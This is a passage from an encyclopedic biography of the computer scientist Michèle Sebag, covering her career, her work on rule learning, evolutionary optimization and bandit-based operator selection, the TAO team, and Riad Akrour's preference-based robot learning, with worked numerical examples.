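# Michèle Sebag: career and work in machine learning

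## From mathematics and industry to a CNRS post, 1975–2001

Michèle Sebag is a French computer scientist who specializes in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve from data or experience. She joined the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), France's national research centre, in 1991. For about two decades she led machine learning research at Orsay, south of Paris, much of that time with Marc Schoenauer, a specialist in evolutionary computation. Her best-known work includes papers she and Schoenauer wrote with the doctoral student Riad Akrour on robots that learn from a person's judgement of which of two behaviours is better. She has also worked on optimization, rule learning and causal modelling. The Académie des technologies elected her in 2017, and she is now emeritus.

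### Posts and laboratories in French research

The CNRS employs researchers in permanent posts, mostly in laboratories it shares with a university or an engineering school. A researcher can therefore be paid by the CNRS, work at an engineering school and supervise students of a university some kilometres away. Biographies that list one employer per period tend to get such careers wrong. Sebag had roughly this kind of arrangement in the 1990s, when she sometimes signed papers with the addresses of two laboratories.

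CNRS researchers belong to one of two grades, the junior *chargé de recherche*, usually "research fellow" in English, and the senior *directeur de recherche*, or research director. A research director need not direct a laboratory. Each grade is divided into classes, hence the abbreviations CR1 and DR1. Sebag (2014) translates these in her *Curriculum Vitae* as "advanced junior scientist" and "senior scientist".

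Inria, the national institute for computer science, organizes its research in small project teams with a fixed term, whose members often come from the CNRS or a university. Sebag and Schoenauer founded one such team, TAO, in 2003. The *habilitation à diriger des recherches* is a qualification that entitles researchers to supervise doctoral students in their own right. They obtain it some years after the doctorate by defending a body of work before a jury.

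### From Thomson-CSF to a doctorate

Sebag studied mathematics at the École normale supérieure in Sèvres, then the women's counterpart of the better-known school in Paris. She gives the year as 1975, presumably when she entered, since she received a master's degree in applied mathematics in 1978. In 1980 she passed the *agrégation*, the competitive examination for teachers, but went into industry.

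Sebag worked from 1980 to 1985 at Thomson-CSF, a French electronics and defence company later renamed Thales. Some online biographies mistakenly name Thomson Corporation, a Canadian publishing group. She became a senior engineer in 1982 and took a master's degree in economics at Nanterre the following year. In the short biography on her homepage, she recalls that she began to learn about computer science, project management and artificial intelligence at the company. Passebon (2016), in *Ces Français ont un incroyable talent*, a trade-press portrait of French AI specialists, dates her first AI work to 1985, for Thomson-CSF. She left that year to become a consulting engineer, working on machine learning and stochastic optimization (search methods that use chance).

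She consulted until 1987. An offer then took her into research: the Laboratoire de mécanique des solides, the solid mechanics laboratory at École Polytechnique, wanted machine learning for numerical engineering. The doctorate followed in 1990, and here biographies disagree, some of them crediting it to Paris-Sud, Paris-Dauphine and École Polytechnique together. Sebag's CV names Université Paris-Dauphine alone, which is the better-supported version, and the homepage explains how the other two came in. The research drew on three laboratories: one at Orsay for machine learning, one at Dauphine for data analysis, and the mechanics laboratory for engineering. She had a supervisor for each field, Yves Kodratoff, Edwin Diday and Joseph Zarka, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project, under *Michèle Sebag*, lists the same three. (The homepage also numbers Dauphine as Paris-10, a slip for Paris-9.)

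In 1991 Sebag joined the CNRS as a research fellow and stayed at the mechanics laboratory, where she became co-head of a group on inverse problems and optimization. Solving an inverse problem means inferring causes from effects, such as the law governing a material from its measured response. She obtained her habilitation at Université Paris-Sud in 1997, under the title "Stochastic Heuristics for Machine Learning & Machine Learning for Stochastic Optimization". Her work that decade covered both topics, using random search to reduce the computation needed for learning and using learning to guide random search. In 2001 she moved to Orsay to lead a group there. Her 2014 CV lists her promotion to research director in 2001, but in another CV she counts her time as a senior researcher from 2002.

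### Learning rules, and rules about rules

Sebag and Schoenauer were already publishing together in the year of her doctorate. They wrote about learned rules, which Besnard, Guyet and Masson (2017) write as "IF Conditions THEN class-label" in *Admissible generalizations of examples as rules*. An invented engineering example is "IF the plate is thin and the load repeats THEN the plate cracks". The learning program starts from a table of past cases with known outcomes and looks for conditions that cover many cases of one class and few of any other, so that the rule will also apply to cases outside the table.

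Rules found this way are often faulty. Two rules may give opposite answers for the same plate, or a rule that generally holds may fail on part of the data. Schoenauer and Sebag (1990), in *Incremental Learning of Rules and Meta-Rules*, proposed keeping the rules and learning how to correct them, rather than discarding them and starting again with more examples.

Schoenauer and Sebag made this possible with an operator they called reduction. It takes a set of examples and a set of rules and produces a new set of examples, which can be pictured as a second table. Each row shows which rules applied to one of the old cases, next to the right answer. These rows are examples like any others, so the same generalization algorithm can run on them. This time it produces rules about rules, such as "if rule 3 and rule 7 both apply, the plate does not crack". They called these meta-rules, because they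 control the earlier rules and so improve the accuracy of the predictions. "Incremental" in the title means that the same algorithm learns a first set of rules and later revises it.

They soon found another use for imperfect rules. *A rule-based similarity measure*, which they published in 1994, presents a method in which a program learns rules from data, redescribes every case in terms of those rules, and then compares the new descriptions. Two plates of different size and material may have very different raw measurements and still count as similar, because the same rules apply to both. In *A numerical strategy to defectuous knowledge using*, Sebag and Schoenauer (1995) built a prediction method on this idea. They observed that a knowledge base is often defective, whether its rules came from an expert or from examples, so their program used the rules only to measure similarity and based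 its predictions on the most similar known cases. The expert no longer had to supply and tune a distance measure by hand, but a property that no rule mentions cannot affect a similarity derived from the rules alone.

Through the 1990s Sebag also worked with Céline Rouveirol on rules in first-order logic, which can describe relations between objects, such as the bonds between atoms in a molecule. Checking whether such a rule covers a case can take a very long time, so they sampled the possible matches at random within a fixed time limit. Sebag's CV lists an individual win in the Predictive Toxicology Evaluation Challenge, a contest in predicting which chemicals cause cancer.

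### Why engineering problems called for random search

Problems at the mechanics laboratory often called for a formula, and classification rules were of limited help in finding one. Schoenauer and Sebag's *Using Domain Knowledge in Evolutionary System Identification* describes one such problem, the indentation test. An experimenter presses a hard cone or pyramid into the surface of a material and records the resisting force. The engineer wants a law that gives the force at each moment from the displacement, its rate of change and the properties of the material. Mechanics supplied such laws only for materials with simple behaviour. For known materials with more complex behaviour, engineers had to run simulations that took a few hours each on a workstation of the time, and for poorly understood materials they had no law at all.

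Classical optimization works poorly here. It needs the unknown expressed as a fixed list of numbers, such as the coefficients of a curve, and an engineer who forces the problem into that form may exclude the best solution before the search begins. Even then, the objective (the score to be improved) tends to be irregular, with many local peaks, and a method that only moves uphill stops at the nearest one.

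Evolutionary algorithms avoid both difficulties. They keep a population of candidate solutions, score each one, discard the worse ones and make new candidates by altering or recombining the rest. They need only the scores, and the candidates can be formulas or shapes as easily as lists of numbers. The drawback is that the number of possible formulas is enormous, and most of them are meaningless.

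With Alain Ratle, Sebag used physical units to reduce that space. A valid physical law never adds metres to seconds, so they wrote a grammar that generates only formulas with consistent units. It represents each unit by its exponents of mass, length and time, so the newton, the unit of force, is (1, 1, −2). Exponents from −2 to 2 give 125 possible units, and for each one the grammar lists every way to build an expression with that unit. For formula trees of depth 10, the number of candidates fell from 820,125 to 24. At depth 34 it fell from about 3.5 × 10²³ to 10¹⁴, still far too many to try one by one. The search with units gave better results than the search without them in every comparison, by an average of six standard deviations.

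The other half of that paper concerns the objective itself and draws on work that Schoenauer did with a different collaborator. The task was to map underground rock layers from recorded sound waves, and geophysicists had recommended a well-understood score that was quick to compute for judging candidate maps. The algorithm found absurd maps that scored better than the true one. Schoenauer and Sebag remark that a first-year student would have rejected these maps, but nothing in the objective ruled them out. Alternating the score with a computationally demanding simulation eliminated them.

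### Replacing a population with a distribution

An evolutionary algorithm stores what it has learned in its population, and a few dozen candidates can hold very little information about a large search space. Population-based incremental learning, which Shumeet Baluja developed in the mid-1990s, stores this information as a probability distribution instead. Baluja's version handled only strings of zeros and ones. In *Extending Population-Based Incremental Learning to Continuous Search Spaces* (1998), Sebag and Antoine Ducoulombier of the Orsay laboratory adapted the method to real numbers, which engineering problems usually involve.

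The binary method is easier to follow and comes first in their paper. For each position in the string, the algorithm holds one number *h*, the probability of drawing a 1 there. Every *h* starts at 0.5, which amounts to knowing nothing. Each generation then goes as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a fresh population at random, using the current probabilities.
2. It scores every string and picks out the best.
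3. It moves each probability slightly towards the corresponding digit of that best string: new *h* = (1 − α) × old *h* + α × digit.
4. It throws the population away and keeps only the probabilities.

The learning rate α sets how far the probabilities move in each generation. With α = 0.01, if a generation's best string has a 1 in some position, the probability of a 1 there rises from 0.5 to 0.505. After a hundred such generations in a row, it reaches about 0.82. A single lucky draw therefore has little effect unless later generations repeat it. No probability reaches 0 or 1, so in theory the algorithm can always produce any string, but in practice it can settle too early.

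For real numbers Sebag and Ducoulombier replaced each probability with a Gaussian, or bell curve. It has a centre *X*, where the algorithm currently expects good values, and a spread σ, which determines how far from the centre it samples. The centre moves according to

new *X* = (1 − α) × old *X* + α × (best + second best − worst)

Suppose *X* is 0.5 for some variable, the two best samples have values of 0.7 and 0.6, and the worst has 0.2. The bracket is then 1.1, and with α = 0.01 the centre moves to 0.506. This is a very small step towards the good samples and away from the bad one. A standard evolution strategy, the usual evolutionary method for real numbers, would have moved straight to its best new candidate.

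The spread was harder to set, and they compared four ways of doing so. A constant spread worked tolerably but kept the search from narrowing down or speeding up. On the first three test problems, letting evolution adjust the spread by itself, or copying it each time from the best current samples, made it keep shrinking, because similar samples led to a smaller spread, which led to still more similar samples. The best option was to treat the spread like the centre and move it by one per cent per generation towards the spread of the best samples.

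They tested the method on six artificial functions of 100 variables, where they expected any reasonable population to represent the space poorly. Each run had 200,000 evaluations, and the figures below are averages over 20 runs. The last column shows the results when the spread was learned slowly from the best fifth of the samples.

| Function | Better is | Evolution strategy | Gaussian method |
|---|---|---|---|
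| F1 | higher | 2.91 | 4.76 |
| F2 | higher | 7.56 | 10.99 |
| F3 | higher | 399 | 4,803 |
| F6 | lower | 174 | 44.4 |
| F7 | lower | −193 | −169 |
| F8 | lower | 489 | 0.0000001 |

Sebag and Ducoulombier claimed a win on five problems out of six, by one or two orders of magnitude. The count is right, but the margin was not that large on all five. On F1 and F2 the gain was less than a factor of two, and on F3 the standard deviation between runs exceeded the average. The best possible score on these three functions is ten million, and the paper acknowledges that every method fell far short of it.

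The method can also find only one optimum, because a single bell curve has a single centre, so Sebag and Ducoulombier suggested evolving several distributions side by side. They knew of one earlier continuous version, which repeatedly halved the range of each variable, but *Population-Based Continuous Optimization*, a later article in the journal *Evolutionary Computation*, also credits Rudlof and Köppen with a Gaussian model in 1996. According to the same article, the Gaussian method and a simple evolution strategy become equivalent when the learning rate is at its maximum, so the difference between them comes from the slow, cumulative update. EDAspy, a Python library for algorithms of this family, implements the 1998 formula for moving the centre and cites Sebag and Ducoulombier for it.

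## Leading a machine learning team at Orsay with Marc Schoenauer

In 2001 Sebag moved to Orsay to lead the Inference and Learning group at the Laboratoire de recherche en informatique (LRI), a computer science laboratory shared by the CNRS and Université Paris-Sud. She gives that year on her homepage, but LRI's *Laboratoire de Recherche en Informatique 2000-2004 report* (2004) puts her arrival in 2002, perhaps because her post was transferred after she moved. Yves Kodratoff, one of her three doctoral supervisors, had led the group before her and stayed on as a member. At the start of 2004 the group had six permanent members and nine doctoral students, in a laboratory of 177 people.

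Schoenauer was a CNRS researcher in the applied mathematics laboratory at École Polytechnique from 1980 to 2001 and then joined Inria, according to ELLIIT's short biography, *Marc Schoenauer*. In 2003 he and Sebag founded TAO (*Thème Apprentissage et Optimisation*, or learning and optimization), which combined her group at LRI with researchers from Inria's Fractal project.

### One team, two heads

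TAO belonged to a research group at LRI and was a project team at Inria. LRI names Sebag as the group's leader and, on its page about the project team, Schoenauer as the team's head. TAO (2009) named both Sebag and Schoenauer in its slides for a meeting between Inria and the university.

A biography of Sebag from a conference at KAUST, a Saudi university, lists her as co-head of the "Machine Learning and Optimization group" from 2001. That date refers to the laboratory group, which she took over two years before TAO existed. Her joint leadership with Schoenauer began in 2003.

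By December 2009 TAO had nine permanent staff, 14 doctoral students, six postdoctoral researchers and two engineers. LRI's *Inference, Apprentissage & Optimisation* (2009), a set of slides, lists ten doctorates, 190 papers and about €1.9 million in contracts for 2005 to 2008.

### What joining learning to optimization meant

The 2009 slides summarize the programme as "Optimization for Machine Learning − Machine Learning for Optimization", nearly the title of Sebag's 1997 habilitation. The first half applies optimization to learning, since a learning program searches for the rule or formula that scores best on some criterion. Most methods of the time needed a mathematically convenient criterion, so researchers often optimized a substitute for the one they cared about. An evolutionary algorithm needs only the scores, so it can optimize the real criterion.

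If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that declares everyone healthy is right 99 per cent of the time but useless. A better measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the program ranks a random ill person above a random healthy one. This measure is hard to optimize because it has many local peaks. Sebag, Jérôme Azé and Noël Lucas optimized it directly with an evolutionary algorithm, in work that included data on cardiovascular disease. LRI reports very good results compared with support vector machines, then a leading method.

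They also drew curves so that doctors could question the results. One picture compared the heaviest and lightest drinkers and showed almost no effect of alcohol on risk. This turned out to be because the study population contained no light drinkers.

Evolutionary algorithms give somewhat different answers on each run, and Sebag also used this variation. With Jérémie Mary, a doctoral student, and colleagues in Orsay and Amsterdam, she combined rankings from many runs of which attributes, or measurements, matter most for a prediction. If each ranking orders any two attributes correctly more often than not, the chance that the combined ranking badly misplaces an attribute falls exponentially with the number of runs.

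One of her main results from these years was that the learning programs of the day did no better than random guessing on some problems. She found this with Marco Botta, Attilio Giordana and Lorenza Saitta in Piedmont, while studying the first-order rules she had worked on with Rouveirol. As a rule gets longer, it goes abruptly from covering nearly every example to covering almost none, and the programs failed in a region linked to this jump. Sebag and Nicolas Baskiotis then took the same experimental approach to C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees. They ran it on many artificial problems and drew a "competence map" of the regions where it fails on average, as a step towards telling users in advance which algorithm suits their data.

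The second half of the slogan was still mostly a plan in 2004. An evolutionary run produces thousands of scored candidates, and researchers usually kept the best one and discarded the rest. The group proposed to learn from those records, for example, when to stop a hopeless run or when a particular way of altering candidates is useful. It also wanted to use an expert's reactions to successive results to model what the expert finds interesting. In the talk *Apprentissage statistique et Optimisation stochastique*, Sebag (2005) described learning as programming by data and optimization as programming by preferences, an idea she later took up with Riad Akrour.

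### Choosing among operators whose usefulness changes

The team's most honoured paper came from work on how to alter candidates. An evolutionary algorithm usually has several variation operators, which make new candidates from old ones. One may change a single digit, another many digits, and a third may splice two candidates together. Big changes often help early in a run but do harm near the end, when the candidates are already good. Users traditionally fixed each operator's rate in advance, which took expertise or many trial runs.

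*Adaptive Operator Selection with Dynamic Multi-Armed Bandits* (2008) proposed a way for the algorithm to choose its operators as it runs. Luis DaCosta, a postdoctoral researcher in the team, and Álvaro Fialho, a doctoral student, wrote it with Schoenauer and Sebag. They divided the problem into deciding how much credit an operator deserves for a new candidate and deciding which operator to use next, given the credits so far. The paper deals only with the second.

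They treated it as a multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that may be better. Here each operator is a machine. A known algorithm, UCB1, gives every operator a score and plays the highest:

score = mean reward + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

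where *n* is the number of times the algorithm has tried this operator and *N* is the number of trials of all operators together. Suppose operator A has a mean reward of 0.5 over 80 trials and operator B a mean of 0.4 over 20. Then *N* is 100, A scores 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.84, and B scores 0.4 + 0.68 = 1.08. The algorithm tries B next, although A has done better, because 20 trials say less about B than 80 do about A. If B's mean stays at 0.4, its bonus shrinks with each trial, and after about 30 more trials A again has the higher score.

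UCB1 assumes that the payouts never change. If A becomes worthless after its 80 trials, its mean is still 0.4 after 20 failures in a row. The longer an operator has been the favourite, the longer the algorithm takes to drop it.

The paper's answer was to add the Page–Hinkley test, a statistical method for detecting changes in a series of measurements. For each operator the algorithm keeps a running total. After every trial it adds the new reward, minus the operator's average so far, plus a small tolerance δ. While rewards are steady the total creeps upwards, and when they drop it falls. Once it is more than a threshold λ below its highest point, the algorithm sets the counts, means and totals of all operators back to zero and starts again. (The step-by-step listing in the paper subtracts the reward from the average, which would detect rises. The general definition, and the authors' concern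 with sudden falls, fit the version given here.)

If an operator earns 5 on each of 50 trials and then begins to earn 1, with δ = 0.15 and λ = 10, the total drops by 3.77, 3.70 and 3.62, and the third poor reward triggers the restart. A low λ allows quick detection of changes but causes false alarms, while a high λ causes missed changes. DaCosta and colleagues also considered reducing the old counts instead of erasing them, but found a full restart more robust.

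### The experiments and the award

They tested the method on artificial rewards, with no evolutionary algorithm running. Five imaginary operators had average rewards of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. After every 50 or 200 steps the operators swapped rewards, and each run had ten such periods. There were three versions:

- In the uniform version, rewards varied a little around the average. The best operator earned between 4 and 6, the next between 3 and 5, and so on.
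- In the Boolean version, every reward was 0 or 10, and the best operator earned 10 half the time.
- In the outlier version, nine rewards in ten were 0 and the tenth was large, 50 for the best operator.

The comparison included two established methods, probability matching and adaptive pursuit. Probability matching uses each operator roughly in proportion to its estimated reward, while adaptive pursuit gives most of the trials to the operator with the highest current estimate. Every method was tuned to its best settings for each test, and results were averaged over 100 runs. The table gives total rewards, with the bandit rewards multiplied by a constant to match the scale of the exploration bonus. Choosing operators at random would earn about 1,500 in the short tests and 6,000 in the long ones.

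| Test | Maximum | Probability matching | Adaptive pursuit | Plain bandit | Bandit with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 50 steps | 2,500 | 1,800 | 2,120 | 2,250 | 2,240 |
| Uniform, 200 steps | 10,000 | 7,360 | 9,190 | 9,460 | 9,750 |
| Boolean, 50 steps | 2,500 | 1,820 | 1,840 | 1,890 | 1,850 |
| Boolean, 200 steps | 10,000 | 7,900 | 8,130 | 8,190 | 7,570 |
| Outlier, 200 steps | 10,000 | 6,500 | 6,660 | 7,120 | 6,230 |

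Restarts clearly helped in only one of these tests, the uniform one with long periods, where they raised the plain bandit's total by about 3 per cent. In the long Boolean test they did worse than probability matching, the oldest method in the comparison. This is probably because a good operator with all-or-nothing rewards often produces several zeros in a row, which look like a drop in its performance, and each unnecessary restart erases what the algorithm has learned. DaCosta and colleagues reported the Boolean result in their abstract and called it surprising. The stronger finding is that some form of bandit scoring beat both older methods in the uniform and Boolean tests.

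They set the outlier test aside as too hard for every method. But they also cited evidence that an operator's rare large successes may be a good measure of its worth in a real evolutionary run, so the case they set aside may be the closest to practice. The same project soon produced a way of crediting operators for their extreme gains instead of their average ones. Another weakness of the earlier method is that it has four settings of its own, including λ, and the authors searched different ranges of λ for different tests, so a user with a new problem would not know which range to try. They found the results fairly insensitive to these settings and left automatic tuning to later work.

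In 2018 the paper was the only winner of the Impact Award of SIGEVO, the evolutionary computation group of the Association for Computing Machinery. The award goes each year to at most three papers from the GECCO conference of ten years earlier that are highly cited and that SIGEVO's executive committee considers seminal. Sebag's CV lists the award as "Test of time award, GECCO 2008-2018". Fialho developed the bandit approach further in a doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Operator Selection for Optimization*, and others still work on it. In a master's thesis at Leiden, *Portfolio Selection in Adaptive Operator Selection for Differential Evolution using Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hermanus (2024) applies it to another family of evolutionary algorithms.

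### MoGo

MoGo, TAO's program for the board game Go, relied on a bandit score of the same kind to guide its Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, it chose moves by their scores, which favoured promising and little-explored moves. When it reached a position it had not stored, it played the game out quickly with partly random moves, then used the result to update the average of every move that led there. It repeated this as long as time allowed and played the move that came out best.

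The Go program MoGo was chiefly the work of others. Sylvain Gelly made it part of his 2007 doctoral thesis and wrote an early technical report on its method with Yizao Wang, Rémi Munos and Olivier Teytaud. *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) describes two extensions that made MoGo the first program to reach dan, or master, level on the small 9×9 board. By the end of 2009, TAO had reported the first win with Black on that board against a top-ranked professional. MoGo had also beaten a top-ranked professional on the full 19×19 board, with a seven-stone handicap in its favour.

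Sebag co-headed the team and, with six others, wrote *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012), a review of the field for *Communications of the ACM*. In her own research, she applied the search method outside Go. With the doctoral student Romaric Gaudel, she treated choosing attributes for a learning program as a one-player game. Each move adds an attribute, and the final score depends on how well the chosen set works on a sample of the data.

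### Editorial, conference and association posts

Sebag was an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* from 1999 to 2003 and joined the editorial board of *Machine Learning*, a leading journal in its field, in 2001. She thus helped run journals in both fields that TAO was meant to combine. In 2001 she and Rouveirol also co-chaired the international conference on inductive logic programming, the study of learning first-order rules. From 2003 she coordinated Paris-Sud's part in PASCAL, a European network of machine learning laboratories. She sat on the council of the CNRS's computer science institute from 2010 to 2014.

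Sebag's CV lists her as president of the French Association for Artificial Intelligence from 2000 to 2007. But in late 2004, LRI listed her only as a member of the association's steering committee since 2000, so the CV's dates may include years on the committee before she became president. She became a fellow of the European association for artificial intelligence in 2010 according to her CV, or in 2011 according to her KAUST biography. Both list her as head of the steering committee of the main European conference on machine learning and data mining from 2015.

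The CV, from about 2018, also lists her as deputy director of LRI but gives no start date. The Chess Programming Wiki calls her head of the laboratory, probably a mistake for this post or for her leadership of the group.

### The end of TAO

Inria limits its project teams to 12 years, and TAO reached the limit at the end of 2016. Two teams succeeded it. Anne Auger and Nikolaus Hansen, specialists in continuous optimization, founded RANDOPT at École Polytechnique with Dimo Brockhoff, who came from an Inria team in Lille. Most of the others, including Sebag and Schoenauer, stayed at Orsay and formed TAU. The split separated some of TAO's leading optimization researchers from its machine learning specialists, though Schoenauer kept evolutionary computation in TAU as well.

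## Doctoral students, and Riad Akrour's work on learning from preferences

In the CV from about 2018, Sebag counts 19 doctorates but names only four of the students: Olivier Bousquet, Jérémie Mary, Nicolas Baskiotis and Riad Akrour. The Mathematics Genealogy Project adds Alexandre Termier. Schoenauer and Sebag also directed Ilya Loshchilov's thesis, *Surrogate-Assisted Evolutionary Algorithms*, according to LRI's record of it.

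| Student | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Olivier Bousquet | 1999–2002 | Statistical theory of learning algorithms |
| Jérémie Mary | 2002–2005 | Active learning, in which a program chooses its own experiments |
| Alexandre Termier | to 2004 | Frequent patterns in XML documents |
| Nicolas Baskiotis | 2005–2008 | Mapping where learning programs fail |
| Ilya Loshchilov | 2009–2013 | Quick substitutes for slow objectives in evolutionary algorithms |
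| Riad Akrour | 2010–2014 | Learning from preferences |

Bousquet later worked at Google in Zurich. Loshchilov and Frank Hutter devised AdamW, a widely used method for training large neural networks.

LRI's *Some invited talks and tutorials*, Sebag's homepage from about 2019, lists six more students then preparing doctorates. She supervised Héri Rakotoarison with Schoenauer, Eléonore Bartenlian with Frédéric Pascal, Roman Bresson with Johanne Cohen, and Nilo Schwencke with Etienne Ollion. The page lists no co-supervisor for her other two students, Armand Lacombe and Victor Berger.

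Sebag's CV dates Akrour's doctorate from 2011, but LRI's thesis record, *Robust Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the start date as 8 November 2010. Akrour defended his thesis on 30 September 2014, with Sebag as director and Schoenauer as co-supervisor. He joined a robot learning group at TU Darmstadt in April 2015, according to the university's *Riad Akrour*. According to Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, he stayed there for more than six years, spent six months at Aalto University in Finland, and has been a researcher at Inria in Lille since 2022. He still held an Inria post in May 2026, when he reviewed a thesis in Paris.

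### Why a robot might learn from rankings

Reinforcement learning finds a policy, a rule for what an agent such as a robot should do in each situation. The programmer supplies a numerical reward, and the program uses trial and error to find a policy that collects as much of it as possible. Choosing the numbers can be hard. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of medicine, where the programmer has to put a figure on a patient's death. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from an expert's demonstration, but the expert has to be able to do the task.

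Akrour's doctorate, funded by the European project Symbrion, began with the problem of controlling a robot swarm. The designer knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, and cannot demonstrate one robot's behaviour. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, compare this to designing the behaviour of an ant so that the colony completes a task. Simulation is a poor substitute for real trials, because the computation it needs grows faster than the size of the swarm and because cheap robots differ from one another. A person can still watch two attempts and say which was better. Preference-based reinforcement learning uses such judgements to learn a policy, with no reward written in advance.

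A German group had a similar idea at the same time. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011), presented at the same conference as Akrour's first paper, proposed ranking the actions available in a given situation after trying each one out, whereas Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag ranked whole behaviours. Johannes Fürnkranz later reviewed Akrour's thesis.

### From behaviour to utility

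All three of Akrour's main papers use the same loop:

1. The robot demonstrates a behaviour.
2. A person ranks it. In 2011 the person placed it among all the earlier behaviours, and in the later papers only said whether it beat the best so far.
3. The program fits a utility function, a formula that scores behaviours, to all the rankings so far.
4. The program searches for a policy that looks promising under that formula, and the robot demonstrates it.

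The policies in the 2011 paper were small neural networks with 121 adjustable weights. These weights are a poor basis for a utility function, because a tiny change in one of them can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere else. Since the person judges the robot's behaviour, the utility function needs to be based on a description of that behaviour.

Akrour and colleagues built this description from the robot's own records. At each moment the robot logs the readings of its eight infrared sensors and the commands to its two motors. If the new reading is close to an earlier one, the program assigns it to the same "sensorimotor state"; otherwise it creates a new state. The program then describes a behaviour by the fraction of time the robot spent in each state. No engineer has to decide in advance that, say, distance from the wall matters. But the number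 of states grows exponentially as the program makes finer distinctions, and two places that produce the same sensor readings count as one.

The utility of a behaviour is a weighted sum of these features, written w·u, where u is the list of features and w the list of weights. Every ranking puts a constraint on the weights:

w·(better − worse) ≥ 1 − slack

The better behaviour should score at least one point more than the worse one. The slack, which cannot be negative, allows exceptions to this constraint. To keep both the weights and the slack small, the program minimizes half the squared length of w plus a constant C times the total slack.

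Suppose two features, each scored from 0 to 1, describe every behaviour, and a person prefers (0.5, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.5). The difference is (0.2, −0.1). If the penalty on slack is high enough, the program returns the weights (4, −2), because 4 × 0.2 + (−2) × (−0.1) = 1 and no smaller weights give 1. After one answer, it therefore treats the first feature as good and the second as bad. Later answers may reverse this, and some states that are valued early in a robot's training lose their value once it behaves better.

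A state the robot has never visited has a weight of zero, so the utility function does not reward the robot for exploring. The 2011 program therefore added a bonus for behaviours unlike those already shown. It raised the bonus after each success and lowered it slightly after each failure.

### The first experiments

The main test was a maze, in which a simulated robot had to reach the far end within 2,000 time steps. Akrour and colleagues replaced the human judge with a formula that ranked attempts higher if they came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. On average over 41 runs, the robot succeeded after 39 demonstrations, compared with 140 for an evolutionary search that used the formula's rankings directly, without fitting a utility function. The advantage disappeared when the program learned utility from the network's weights instead of the robot's behaviour.

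The judge saw only 39 behaviours. Between demonstrations the robot tried out about 70 policies on its own, in ten generations of seven, and showed only the most promising. The method saves a person's time but takes more of the robot's. Each new behaviour was ranked against all the earlier ones, so 39 demonstrations gave the program up to 741 pairwise rankings.

In a second test, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the learned utility function cut the number of demonstrations by a factor of about ten. On a grid of 16 squares, however, a method that searched only for novelty found a solution sooner, after about 20 demonstrations rather than 30. A grid that small allows few distinct behaviours, so exploring them at random works well.

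The authors could prove convergence only for an artificial task, in which an agent must walk to the far end of a row of N cells. In each round, the program has at least a 1 in *e*N chance (about 1 in 27 for ten cells) of generating a policy that goes exactly one cell further than the best so far. It then selects that policy if the exploration bonus is small enough.

### Choosing what to show next

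With few rankings, many different sets of weights fit equally well. The 2011 method picked one of them and added its exploration bonus. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, short for "Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning", considered all of them instead. They adapted a criterion that Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier had developed for recommending products, the expected utility of selection:

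EUS(u) = average over w of max(w·u, w·best)

For each plausible set of weights, the program takes the higher of the candidate's utility and the current best's, because the person will keep the better one. It then averages these values.

Suppose the best behaviour so far has features (0.5, 0.4), and the rankings leave two sets of weights equally likely, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The program can choose between two candidates.

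| Behaviour | Utility under (1, 0) | Utility under (0.6, 0.8) | Average | Average if the better is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current best (0.5, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 | |
| Candidate A (0.3, 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Candidate B (0.6, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The program shows A, although B has the higher average and is the safer choice. B beats the current best under both sets of weights, so the program would learn nothing new from the person's answer. A is worse than the current best under the first set and much better under the second. If the person dislikes A, the program can rule out the second set of weights, and the robot still has its old behaviour.

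A real problem has infinitely many possible weights in hundreds of dimensions, so Akrour and colleagues approximated the average. For each candidate, the program solves the ranking problem twice, once assuming the candidate wins and once assuming it loses. Each solution represents all the weights consistent with that outcome, and the program gives it more influence the more easily it fits the earlier rankings. In tests on random points in 10 to 100 dimensions, the approximation came close to a much slower sampling method, though less so in higher dimensions. The approximation lacks the guarantees that Viappiani and Boutilier had proved for the exact criterion.

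APRIL was tested on two standard problems, again with formulas as judges. In one, a car must reach the top of a mountain. In the other, the program sets a cancer patient's monthly drug dose for a year, and the formula ranks treatments by the sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end, with the lowest ranked best. Averaged over 101 runs, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings on each problem. Inverse reinforcement learning reached that level sooner, in two rounds on the cancer problem and about seven on the car problem, but it had started with an expert's demonstration.

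The cancer policy was a network with 397 adjustable numbers, too many for 15 yes-or-no answers to determine. The answers only had to shape the utility function, because the program searched for the network. CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that used the judge's preferences without a utility function, did not catch up in the rounds tested.

### Allowing for the person's mistakes

People make mistakes, and they are more likely to do so early in the loop, when every behaviour is hopeless and the comparisons seem pointless, and near the end, when all the behaviours are good and hard to tell apart. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag began to deal with errors due to mistakes or lack of interest in *Interactive Robot Education*, a 2013 workshop paper. They treated the problem most fully in *Programming by Feedback*, written with Jean-Christophe Souplet for the 2014 International Conference on Machine Learning.

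Let z be the true difference in utility between two behaviours. The model assumes that a person always answers correctly when the difference is larger than some threshold δ. For smaller differences, the chance of preferring the first behaviour is

(δ + z) / 2δ

With δ = 0.2 and z = 0.1, the person is right three times in four, and when z is zero the answer is a coin toss. The program does not know δ, so it treats every value from 0 to a maximum M as equally likely. Averaging over these values gives

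P(first preferred) = ½ + (z / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / |z|))

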